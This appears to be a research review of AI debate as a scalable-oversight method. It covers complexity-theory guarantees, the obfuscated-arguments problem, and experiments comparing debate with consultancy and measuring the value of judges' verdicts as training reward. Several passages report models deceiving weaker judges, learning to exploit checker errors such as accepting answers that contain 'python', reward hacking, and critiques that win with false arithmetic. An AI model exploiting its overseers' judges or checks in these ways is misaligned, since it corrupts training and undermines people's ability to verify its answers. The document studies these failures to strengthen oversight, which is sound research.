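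There is only suggestive evidence that debate's gain shrinks for judges weaker than the debaters when nothing is hidden from the judge. The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 fit that account, but no published interaction test confirms it for a weaker judge. GPT-3.5's small gain on closed questions is also only suggestive, since it is not statistically significant after correction.

The contrast between people and Claude Sonnet 4 on technical topics belongs in the same category, although the judge changes rather than the task. Across the three debate groups, people gained about 10 points from debate and Sonnet 4 lost about 6. This difference of about 16 points has a margin of error of about 11, even ignoring the pairing of answers before and after the debate, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Sonnet 4's loss was not statistically significant by itself, and its much higher starting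 accuracy could explain the contrast.

Two other claims lack statistical support. The claim that debate's advantage disappears on questions with images rests on a single task and a single judge. The claim that it disappears on GPQA when the debaters lose the expert's explanation rests on 128 questions in each version, so the change in debate's advantage would have a margin of error of 11 to 16 points. Kenton and colleagues did not test GPQA separately. Both claims may be true, but reliably detecting a five-point change in debate's advantage would require about 1,250 questions of each type, even if the two protocols led to different outcomes on only a fifth of them.

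## What complexity theory predicts about tasks and protocols

Experiments with a few hundred questions can detect only large differences between protocols, so it helps to know where to expect them. Complexity theory offers some predictions. Theorists replace the judge with an algorithm of limited computing power and study which questions that algorithm can settle alone, with one adviser, or with two advisers who disagree.

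### P, NP and PSPACE

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. For example, the question of whether a list of numbers adds up to a given total is in P.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding a route that visits 200 addresses in under 100 kilometres may require an enormous search, but anyone given such a route can measure it.

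PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited. PSPACE contains NP, which contains P. Most complexity theorists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues used these classes to describe what debate could add. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* and assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

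| Statements before the verdict | The answer is "yes" if | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H* accepts the question | P |
| One, from an adviser | some statement *x* makes *H* accept | NP |
| Two, from opposing debaters | some *x* makes *H* accept whatever reply *y* the opponent gives | A class that contains NP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | the first debater can always make *H* accept in the end, whatever the opponent replies | PSPACE |

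Direct answering corresponds to the row with no statements, and an adviser who makes a single case corresponds to NP. The PSPACE result follows from a standard theorem that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a game where players alternate moves and the answer is "yes" exactly when the first player can force a win. The judge only has to check the end of the game, much as a novice can count the score after two Go masters have played.

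Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies and do not expect machine learning to solve every PSPACE problem. The results also depend on a judge that never makes mistakes on problems it is able to solve.

### A disputed total

Suppose a ledger lists 1,024 payments, and debater A says they total £51,340. The true total is £51,330. The judge can look up any payment but has no time to add them all up.

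A has to state a total for each half of the ledger, say £25,900 for the first 512 payments and £25,440 for the rest. The judge checks that the two figures add up to £51,340. Since A's overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong. Debater B, who has added up the ledger, says the second one is. A then splits those 512 payments into two blocks of 256 and gives a total for each, and B again says which total is wrong.

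After ten rounds the disputed block is a single payment. A says it was £50, but the judge looks it up and finds it was £40. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number. If A's total had been right, A could have told the truth at every step, and the last figure would have matched the ledger whichever blocks B chose. A ledger of about a million payments would take only 20 additions and one look-up.

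A lone adviser could support the same false total with a full set of subtotals and one false payment figure. Nobody would tell the judge where to look. A judge who checked 512 payments at random would find the false one only half the time, and would have to check all 1,024 to be certain.

Irving and colleagues give a version of this procedure for counting the primes below a very large number. The judge adds and subtracts as the debaters narrow the range, and at the end checks whether one number is prime.

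### One adviser and a judge who checks at random

The advantage the table shows for two advisers over one holds only if the lone adviser makes a single statement to a judge who does not use randomness. Shamir proved in 1992 that a single adviser can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE question if the judge can ask a series of randomly chosen questions. Consultancy with this kind of questioning therefore reaches the same class as debate.

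Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example of a random check, Freivalds' test. An adviser claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers gives a third table. The judge multiplies each table by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. For tables of 100 by 100, this takes about 30,000 steps, compared with about a million multiplications to redo the calculation. A false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing one test and about a 3% chance of passing five. The adviser does not know the random column in advance, so the judge does not need an opponent to point out the error.

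These random checks depend on the mathematical structure of the problem. Shamir's method rewrites the question as statements about polynomials, which is impossible if some steps consist of asking a person whether a paragraph is misleading. Theorists treat such a person as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that Shamir's theorem fails with some oracles. The debate theorem still holds because the debaters never need to rewrite the judge's decision in another form. This is the main theoretical reason to add a second adviser.

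Even with an oracle, one adviser is sometimes enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the question about the ledger is whether most payments went to local suppliers, and the answer would stay the same despite errors in up to 10% of the entries. An adviser can then reverse the answer only by misreporting more than 10% of the entries, and 44 random look-ups would catch this about 99% of the time. In one of the paper's protocols, the number of look-ups depends only on the share of wrong answers the result can tolerate, not on the length of the computation.

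The ledger's exact total is not robust, because one false entry changes it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that no single-adviser method can work for all computations that use an oracle. But they argue that a conclusion based on fallible human judgements should not depend on every one of them being right. They also object that debate needs two advisers of equal ability, at least one of whom is truthful. Some later debate theorems don't require equal ability, but those theorems still need an honest debater who can play well.

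So theory favours debate over consultancy specifically when one hidden error can overturn the conclusion and the judge has no mathematical shortcut for finding it.

### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. If honest debaters need far more computation than dishonest ones, the theorem doesn't help in practice. Doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2023 paper, removes this problem for one class of tasks. If a computation takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays constant as *T* grows.

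In the simplest version, debater A writes out the entire computation, debater B names one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. In the ledger dispute, A would write out all 1,023 additions at once instead of revealing two totals per round, and B would point to the faulty addition. One long statement and a single objection can therefore replace the ten short rounds.

People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgements that vary at random. In their example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one step is to exclude studies with clear flaws. A estimates that 75% of people would call a particular study flawed. If B objects, a sample of human raters judges the study, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

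This version works well only if small errors in the individual judgements do not add up to a large error in the conclusion. The paper measures the conclusion's sensitivity to these errors by a number *K*, and the required number of human judgements grows with *K*². The constants are also large. Even with *K* equal to 1, the protocol as written has the judge draw about 20 million samples when B objects to a human judgement. The theorem describes how the judge's work grows with the length of the task, and is not an estimate of how much work oversight would take in practice.

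A more basic limitation is that A must write out an argument in which a person could check every step. If a model drafts a contract, it would have to justify each clause in full, even though the judge would read only one of the justifications. Such an argument may not exist for some of what a model has learned, or may be too long to write.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debaters can avoid writing out the full argument by expanding only the part they disagree about, as in the ledger dispute. But B won that dispute because adding up half a ledger is easy. If B can't tell which half contains the error, the method fails even when B knows there is one.

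*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. Debater A falsely says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims about the ranges must be false, but debater B can't tell which without factoring the number. If B picks a range at random, A will probably be right about it and win.

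Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics problems. Debaters with the wrong answer built long arguments whose flaw an equally competent opponent could not locate. But when an honest argument is long and complicated, a dishonest opponent can also say that it must contain a mistake somewhere, and a judge may be unable to tell the two situations apart.

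In prover-estimator debate, the prover, A, still breaks the claim into smaller ones, but the estimator, B, gives a probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. A then has to choose a smaller claim whose probability is wrong and say whether the probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim and ends with a simple one that a human judges. A is rewarded for correctly identifying B's errors.

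In the example with the factors, suppose A divides the possibilities into eight ranges and nobody can tell which one contains a factor. The protocol lets B estimate the eight claims jointly, so B can say that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 7/8 chance of being true, but they cannot all be true. A cannot predict much better where the factor lies, so A has no large error to point out and gains little by lying. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that B can find estimates this good with not much more computation than A uses, if each claim has only a few parts.

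The protocol protects against false arguments by rejecting some true ones. An honest prover is sure to win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A number *ρ* measures instability. If each part has at most a small chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρε* of being wrong. A finding that two-thirds of studies support a drug has *ρ* = 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to fail before the majority disappeared. A proof with eight steps has *ρ* = 8, because an error in any step defeats it.

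The theorem guarantees savings over writing out the full argument only when *ρ* is much smaller than the number of parts, so it offers little for long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be very small. It is 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) for an argument that the debaters divide *d* times, or 1/4,096 when *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 5. A training process would have to detect that advantage among much larger random variations in reward.

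The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how the paper defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the guarantees described here are from the July 2026 revision.

### How much of the transcript the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by a question's debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict. The main theorem is that for every question debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. Making the input a thousand times longer therefore adds only a fixed number of bits.

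Again, one debater writes out the working and the other points to an error. Suppose a computation has about a million elementary logic operations. A writes down the result of each, and B gives the position of one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits for the position, then three more for that operation's result and its two inputs, so most of the 23 bits specify where to look.

No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on the ones before it, can reach at most 2^*k* different positions. If the answer can depend on any of *n* input bits, the judge must be able to reach all *n* of them. So 2^*k* must be at least *n*, which means the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits.

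The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so B always finds the error if there is one. It counts the judge's work but not the debaters', which includes writing a transcript that may be extremely long. The obfuscated-arguments problem does not arise under these assumptions, but it could once the debaters' computing power is limited.

### When the judge can check alone

The theory predicts that debate adds nothing when the judge can answer the question alone. Consistent with this, debate added nothing for Gemini Pro 1.5 on closed questions, most of which the model could answer alone.

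But debate made this judge significantly worse, which the theory cannot explain, because an ideal judge who gains nothing from a debate can ignore it. The theory also cannot explain the losses of Gemma 7B, or of the small open-weight models on technical topics, because the algorithm *H* applies its checks correctly no matter how persuasive a debater is. Complexity theory can therefore predict where advice could help, but not where it will do harm.

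A judge may also fail to make a check it is capable of making, as happened on the short logic puzzles. In theory, debate reduces a long argument to a step like those in the puzzles. If the judge gets such steps wrong, narrowing the argument further cannot help.

### When a short proof exists

On questions in NP, a single adviser can supply a proof that the judge can check, so adding an opponent should help little. An adviser defending a false answer has no valid proof to offer, and the judge should notice this.

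The ARC puzzles in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues come close to this case. The rule behind a puzzle is short and the judge can test it against the example grids, so the theory predicts that an opponent would add little. Yet debate clearly beat open consultancy on these puzzles. Judges often accepted a lone proposer's false rule even though they could have tested it, so an opponent was useful.

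The programming results fit the theory better. In general, no short statement proves that a program works on every input, but one input on which it fails proves that it does not. The proposer offers a program, the critic offers an input, and the judge traces the program on that input, so the task belongs in the two-statement row of the table. One of the critic's successes with the larger Qwen pair had this form. The critic supplied the true minimum for a tree problem, and the judge confirmed the failure on a small example. The structure of the task shows only that a wrong program has such an input. The critic still has to find it, and debate failed to help on the same programming problems when the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong programs.

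### Hidden passages

Reading tasks with a hidden passage resemble the theoretical case of a judge who can read only a small part of the evidence. In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested an extreme version with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that received only the pixels the debaters revealed, and the debaters could not lie about a pixel's value. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

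Verified quotes serve the same purpose in the QuALITY experiments, since a debater cannot invent them. They also help explain why a lone consultant does badly there. A quote can show that Ines worried about money, but a judge would need the whole story to confirm that she had no other motive. If she had one, an opponent could show it with a single quote. This fits the finding that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, even though they saw less of the story.

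The likeness is limited, though, because a strong judge could read these stories and answer well without help. Debate's success on them shows that opposing debaters can direct a judge to evidence. The stronger claim in the theory is that they can do so even when the complete argument is far too long for the judge to work through.

### Long arguments and recalled facts

Debate should help most on a long argument that breaks down into steps the judge can check. Most closed questions in the experiments don't involve such an argument. MMLU and TruthfulQA mainly test whether someone knows a fact, and school mathematics needs only a few steps. Even a hard GPQA question often depends on specialist knowledge that neither debater can demonstrate to the judge.

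Irving and colleagues noted this restriction. Debaters can reveal small parts of a large body of evidence only if they cannot falsify what they reveal, and two debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin. A remembered boiling point is like the hidden coin when the judge can't look it up. The theorems do not apply to such questions, so debate's weak results on them are little evidence against the theorems.

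They may still be evidence against relying on the theorems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems are likely to surpass people more by learning facts about the world that people have not learned than by doing more computation. If so, the closed questions resemble the future problem in an important way, while the theory is about an advantage in computation.

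### More rounds

The table of complexity classes suggests that more rounds should let a judge settle harder questions. In the experiments without training, extra rounds either lowered accuracy or made no significant difference to it. They did help a deliberately weakened judge in a later training experiment.

The theory would predict part of this null result, because two statements are enough for tasks where one counterexample or one quotation settles the question. The successful judges in Elasky and colleagues' study gave nearly the same verdicts after the critic's opening assessment as after a full debate, which is consistent with two statements being enough for the programming problems.

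The judge's accuracy need not rise steadily with each round of debate. After three rounds of the ledger dispute, the debaters still disagree about a block of 128 payments, and the judge has no more reason to believe one than the other. The judge gets nearly all the useful information in the last round, when it looks up the payment. An experiment that compared one round with three would find no benefit from the extra rounds, even though ten rounds would settle the dispute.

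The language-model debates had no rule requiring the debaters to narrow their disagreement, so they could repeat a point, start a new one or answer only part of the opponent's case. Adding rounds to such a debate gives the judge more text but does not bring the dispute closer to something the judge can check. The null result is evidence against lengthening free-form debates like these, but it hardly tests the procedure in the theorems.

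### Optimal players and a fair test

Defenders of the theory can also reply that the theorems describe optimal players, while most of the experiments prompted existing models that had never trained for debate. That difference matters because many debaters who had the right answer lost by choosing poor quotations. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself, would bring debaters close to optimal play, as it had in Go.

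It is fair to reply that results from untrained debaters are not evidence against the theorems, but by the same reasoning, debate's advantage on hidden passages does not support them either.

Even if a winning honest strategy exists, training may not find it. Lechner and colleagues point out that most theoretical work on debate assumes the debaters already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from verdicts. They construct cases in which opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that for some problems on which a perfect judge would limit the debaters to 10 mistakes, five wrong verdicts can force on the order of 50.

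A fair test would need questions whose answers depend on a long computation or a large body of evidence, with each step simple enough for the judge to check. Auditing a large ledger or reviewing several hundred studies would qualify. The experimenters could vary the length, for example from 16 entries to 1,024. If the theory is right, judges who answer alone in a fixed amount of time should become less accurate as the task grows, while judges of a debate should stay nearly as accurate. An advantage for debate at a single length would be much weaker evidence.

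The experimenters would also have to measure how reliably the judge checks a single step. A judge who is right on 95% of checks has only a 57% chance of getting all eleven checks right in the ledger dispute, but at 99% the chance is 90%. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which each person judged one step of an argument. The judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. They also note that formal analyses of debate define what is correct by human judgement, so a theorem showing that debate needs few judgements doesn't guarantee a correct result when those judgements are wrong.

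The debaters should train under the rules of the protocol, with enough rounds to reach a step the judge can check. The comparison should include a trained lone adviser whose judge makes random checks, because Chen and colleagues' results suggest this could match debate when the conclusion is robust. On some questions, the false argument should have a flaw that a competent opponent can locate, and on others, a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can find. The theory predicts that ordinary debate will succeed on the first group and fail on the second, where prover-estimator debate will still keep a false argument from winning.

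## Judge accuracy as a proxy for training value

Most experiments so far rank protocols by judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, which is useful to someone deciding whether to believe a verdict. A developer who trains a model on the verdicts wants that model to answer more questions correctly afterwards. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that research had so far made the supervisor more accurate, whereas the goal is to make the trained model more accurate. The protocol with the most accurate judge does not necessarily improve the trained model's accuracy.

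### The reward gap

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. Let *t* be the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one, and *p* the share of questions the model answers correctly. Judge accuracy is

*pt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*),

and the model's average reward is

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*).

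If *p* rises by one percentage point, the average reward rises by *t* − *f* points. This difference, known as Youden's *J*, is how much more reward the model gets on average for being right than for being wrong. The table compares two invented protocols and a judge who approves everything, for a model that is right 80% of the time.

| | *t* | *f* | Judge accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol one | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
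| Protocol two | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Judge approves everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |

Protocol one's judge is far more accurate, but protocol two gives the model a slightly stronger incentive to answer correctly. Judge accuracy depends mostly on *t* here because most of the model's answers are correct. If the model answered fewer than 53% of the questions correctly, protocol two would also have the more accurate judge.

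When exactly half of the answers are correct, accuracy equals (1 + gap) / 2, so accuracy and the gap always agree. Assigned consultancy has this even split by design, but open consultancy does not, so its accuracy can be misleading. In the 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues, open consultancy gave the higher accuracy on hidden-passage questions, but its consultants were about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong, so the gap was close to zero. Training on those verdicts would have rewarded right and wrong answers almost equally.

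The gap is also an incomplete measure. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several answers to each question and scores each as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the advantage of a correct answer under GRPO is therefore the gap divided by that standard deviation. This is 1.04 for protocol one and 0.91 for protocol two, which puts protocol one ahead again. Accuracy is still a poor guide under GRPO, since the judge who approves everything is more accurate than protocol two's judge, yet the model learns nothing from that judge.

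In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of accuracy. The coefficient is calculated from the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts and rejects. For a fixed share of right answers, it is proportional to the gap divided by the standard deviation, so it would also be higher for protocol one (0.42 against 0.37).

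Rad and colleagues also tested the role of the gap in training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems with GRPO and randomly corrupted the test verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the start. The table shows averages over five runs per setting. The judge accuracies are calculated from *t*, *f* and the model's starting score.

| *t* | *f* | Gap | Judge accuracy at the start | Problems solved after training |
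|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 81% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 91% | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 39% | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 41% | 0.2% |

The trained model's score falls at every step as the gap shrinks, but it tracks judge accuracy less closely. A judge with 91% accuracy trained a worse model than one with 81%. A judge with 39% accuracy improved the model, while one with 41% destroyed its performance. In Rad and colleagues' theory, any positive gap eventually leads to the same final performance and a smaller gap only slows progress, but their runs were too short to check this.

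In the proposer-critic experiments, Elasky and colleagues report how a critic's opening assessment changed the rates at which the judge accepted correct and wrong programs. With the larger Qwen pair, acceptance rose by 1.8 points for correct programs and fell by 35.0 points for wrong ones, so the gap between the two rates widened by about 37 points. Because roughly three-quarters of the programs were correct, the same changes would raise accuracy by only 10 or 11 points. The gap widened by 33 points for the Gemini pair and 25 for the Opus pair, and changed by no more than 4 points for the two pairs that debate did not help. After reading the critic, the Opus judge accepted 8.5 points more of the wrong programs but 33.3 points more of the correct ones. Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on these verdicts, and they caution that better labels do not guarantee a better model.

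### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Elasky and colleagues argue that wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The experiment by Rad and colleagues seems to support this. Of the two judges with a gap of 0.3, the one that made only wrong rejections trained a model that was 1.4 points better.

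Both arguments have weaknesses. When the judge rejects a correct answer, an algorithm that compares each answer with the group's average makes that answer less likely in future, as well as withholding the reward. The 1.4-point difference may also depend on how weak the model was. By the GRPO formula, a correct answer's advantage at the start was 1.56 with the judge that made only wrong rejections and 0.68 with the one that made only wrong acceptances. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the figures are 0.70 and 1.26, so the second judge gives the larger advantage.

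A better reason to fear wrong acceptances is that a model can learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers and model judges that supply rewards. Random errors mostly slowed learning. Wrong acceptances that the model could learn to trigger made its progress stall or collapse, sometimes even when they were rare at first. In one arithmetic experiment, a model reached 85.6% accuracy when trained with a reliable checker, but ended at 0.6% with a checker that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The trick works on every question, so the model earns no extra reward for solving any of them. When the trick worked only half the time, the model did not learn it.

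When a checker wrongly rejects a right answer, the model gains no such shortcut, and it can sometimes find another way to express the answer. In one case, a model began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

So the argument applies to exploitable errors and has little bearing on others. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of incomplete program tests that inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, apparently because the model could not learn to exploit the missing tests. Rejecting correct answers also harms training. When researchers fixed a rule-based mathematics checker's wrong rejections, the trained model's score rose from 51.8 to 54.5.

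These averages may understate the harm of wrong rejections by a weak judge, because the judge is likely to reject correct answers it cannot follow. One model that checked solutions without an answer key rejected 0.6% of the correct ones in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest quarter. A model trained on such verdicts would get the least reward for correctly solving the hardest problems, which are the ones people most need help with.

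### Why a starting accuracy may not last

The values of *t* and *f* describe how a judge responds to a particular model's answers, and training changes those answers. Training favours whatever the judge accepts, so the wrong answers that remain will tend to be the ones that convince the judge.

Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that accepted 32% of a weaker model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's. If a judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose by the same amount during training while it still accepted 90% of correct ones, the gap between the two rates would shrink from 0.58 to 0.07. The cited figures compare different models, not stages of one training run, and Gupta and Joshi say there is little direct evidence of how checkers' errors change during training. But they found other signs that a checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers predicts little about its value for training.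 One checker was far more accurate than a standard tool for mathematics, yet using it for rewards improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

A protocol that ranks first before training could therefore lose its lead if its judge is easier to mislead. In the full training runs by Kenton and colleagues, judge quality declined when one model tried to please the judge but held up for much longer in debate. Earlier studies looked for the same pattern with methods that needed less compute.

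### More persuasive debaters and consultants

Khan and colleagues made their advisers more persuasive without training them. In one method, the adviser chose each speech from a larger number of drafts. In another, it revised its draft after reading criticism of it. They applied these methods to four language models to create 20 debaters of varying skill, then held a tournament to give the debaters Elo ratings, which are used in chess to estimate a player's strength from wins and losses.

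Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. Judges were more accurate when the debater had a higher rating. Neither the selection of drafts nor the ratings used the answer key, so a developer could raise judge accuracy this way without knowing any answers.

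In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because selecting among drafts helped those arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made their models good at arguing for correct answers but poor at arguing for wrong ones, which left more room to improve at deception.

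Part of this decline follows arithmetically from how often the judge agrees with the consultant. If a judge sides with an assigned consultant 90% of the time, it must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. In debate, when one side becomes more persuasive, the other becomes less so, and better advocacy therefore does not force accuracy down. Michael considers the judge in this experiment "way too exploitable", since it sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. A more sceptical judge might have shown a smaller decline.

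The ranking of the two protocols therefore held under this kind of optimisation, and debate's lead grew. But some of the rise in judge accuracy under debate may come from the debaters' reading skill rather than the pressure to win. The choice of language model predicted persuasiveness better than the number of drafts did, and a better model also understands the story better and finds better quotations.

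### Trained debaters on hidden-passage questions

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes training debaters with reinforcement learning. The debaters, versions of Claude 2, could read a QuALITY story that the judge could not. Each gave one speech without seeing the other's. The debater the judge favoured earned a reward that grew with the judge's confidence, and the other lost the same amount. In the main experiment, the judge was also learning, from the correct answers to 1,586 training questions.

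On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments and stayed at about 67%, so debate's lead over direct answering grew from 6 points to 11.

The growth seems to come from the judge's training. Later debaters beat earlier ones, but for any given judge, stronger debaters did not change accuracy much. Radhakrishnan thought this probably reflected the limits of the models at the time. The experiment had no consultancy baseline, so it shows only that debate kept its lead over direct answering, with a judge whose training required an answer key.

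Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to debate while keeping the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, fixed. Before the experiment, the judge had sided with consultants 72% of the time, so they trained it on human verdicts from earlier studies to make it less agreeable and its stated confidence more realistic.

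At each turn in a training debate, the debater wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The judge's confidence at the end of each version showed which speech had worked better and by how much. The researchers then trained the debater with a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. They used the same method to train a consultant to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent.

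On 433 test questions, training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but its accuracy with consultants showed no trend.

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy. Single consultancy is assigned consultancy without questions from the judge. In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer, the judge assesses the two cases separately, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant sees the other's. The accuracies are averages over all stages of training.

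| Protocol | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of debate's 9-point lead over single consultancy comes from the judge hearing both sides. Letting the debaters see and reply to each other's arguments adds at most two of those points.

The table cannot show whether double consultancy would do as well as debate if models were trained for it. All three forms of consultancy used the same model, which had been trained only to win at single consultancy. A model trained for double consultancy would learn to convince a judge who also reads the opposing case. Radhakrishnan's debaters were trained under nearly those conditions, and the judge did not clearly benefit as they got stronger. But the two studies used different debaters, judges and training methods, so the lack of replies between debaters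 may not be the reason.

The trained speeches may help explain why debate and single consultancy diverged. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech repeated ones from their first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the debaters and consultants with GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. Win rates with GPT-4o and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, who had apparently learned habits that worked on one particular judge.

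Debate therefore still ranked above single consultancy after light training, and the trends suggest that its lead would grow with more training. The judge's verdicts improved in both studies, but neither study shows that debate makes a model's own answers more accurate, because the debaters had to argue for assigned answers and earned nothing for choosing correctly. Each question also offered one right answer. Michael notes that researchers have hardly explored how a judge should choose between two wrong answers to push a model in the right direction.

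### Selecting against the judge

In 2026, the research organisation Arcadia Alignment measured the model's own answers using best-of-*N*, a substitute for training. The model writes *N* answers, and the experimenters keep the one the judge rates highest. A larger *N* selects more strongly for answers the judge rates highly, without changing the model.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every combination with a "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" was the score. To imitate a trained critic, the experimenters gave more weight to the critiques that lowered a solution's score the most. They then favoured the solutions that scored best against those critiques, and checked how often the selected solutions were correct. The debaters alone cost about $500 per question,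 so the main experiment covered only 28 questions, each of which Sonnet solved in at most 60% of its attempts.

Ten of these were programming questions. Selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding an ordinary critic, with no selection among its critiques, removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Optimising the critic or the rebuttal gave no significant extra gain.

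The other two tasks gave different results. On ARC puzzles, selecting by the judge's opinion alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, so the unaided judge was already a useful source of reward. On formal proofs in the Lean language, a critic helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate. Extra thinking did not explain debate's benefit on the programming questions or the puzzles.

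The null result for the optimised critic is only weak evidence that a critic needs no training. Arcadia Alignment calls its results inconclusive on this point because its estimates become noisier as selection grows stronger. The optimised critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, usually by finding an input on which the program failed. On at least one other question, where no critique found such an input, the optimised critic made the selected solutions worse.

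This kind of selection can reward a critique that finds a real failure but supports it with false arithmetic that the judge does not catch. One successful critique concerned a program that was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. The critique tried a centre with two neighbours, where the program's formula gives 6, and asserted that the right answer was 4. The judge's approval of the program fell to zero, compared with 59% after a weaker critique. The formula is wrong, but the right answer is 5: one step out, one step back and on average three more to reach the other neighbour.

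These experiments were not designed to rank the protocols by judge accuracy, and they provide little evidence about that ranking. Arcadia Alignment points out that the proposer can improve even if judge accuracy doesn't rise, as long as the judge's scores are informative on average. For the programming questions, that condition failed under selection when the judge worked alone and held when the judge had a critic.

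Best-of-*N* is also a less demanding test than training. It can only choose among answers the model already gives, one question at a time, so the model cannot learn a trick on one question and use it on the rest. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats success under best-of-*N* as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in reinforcement learning.

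## Reinforcement learning from debates with a weaker judge

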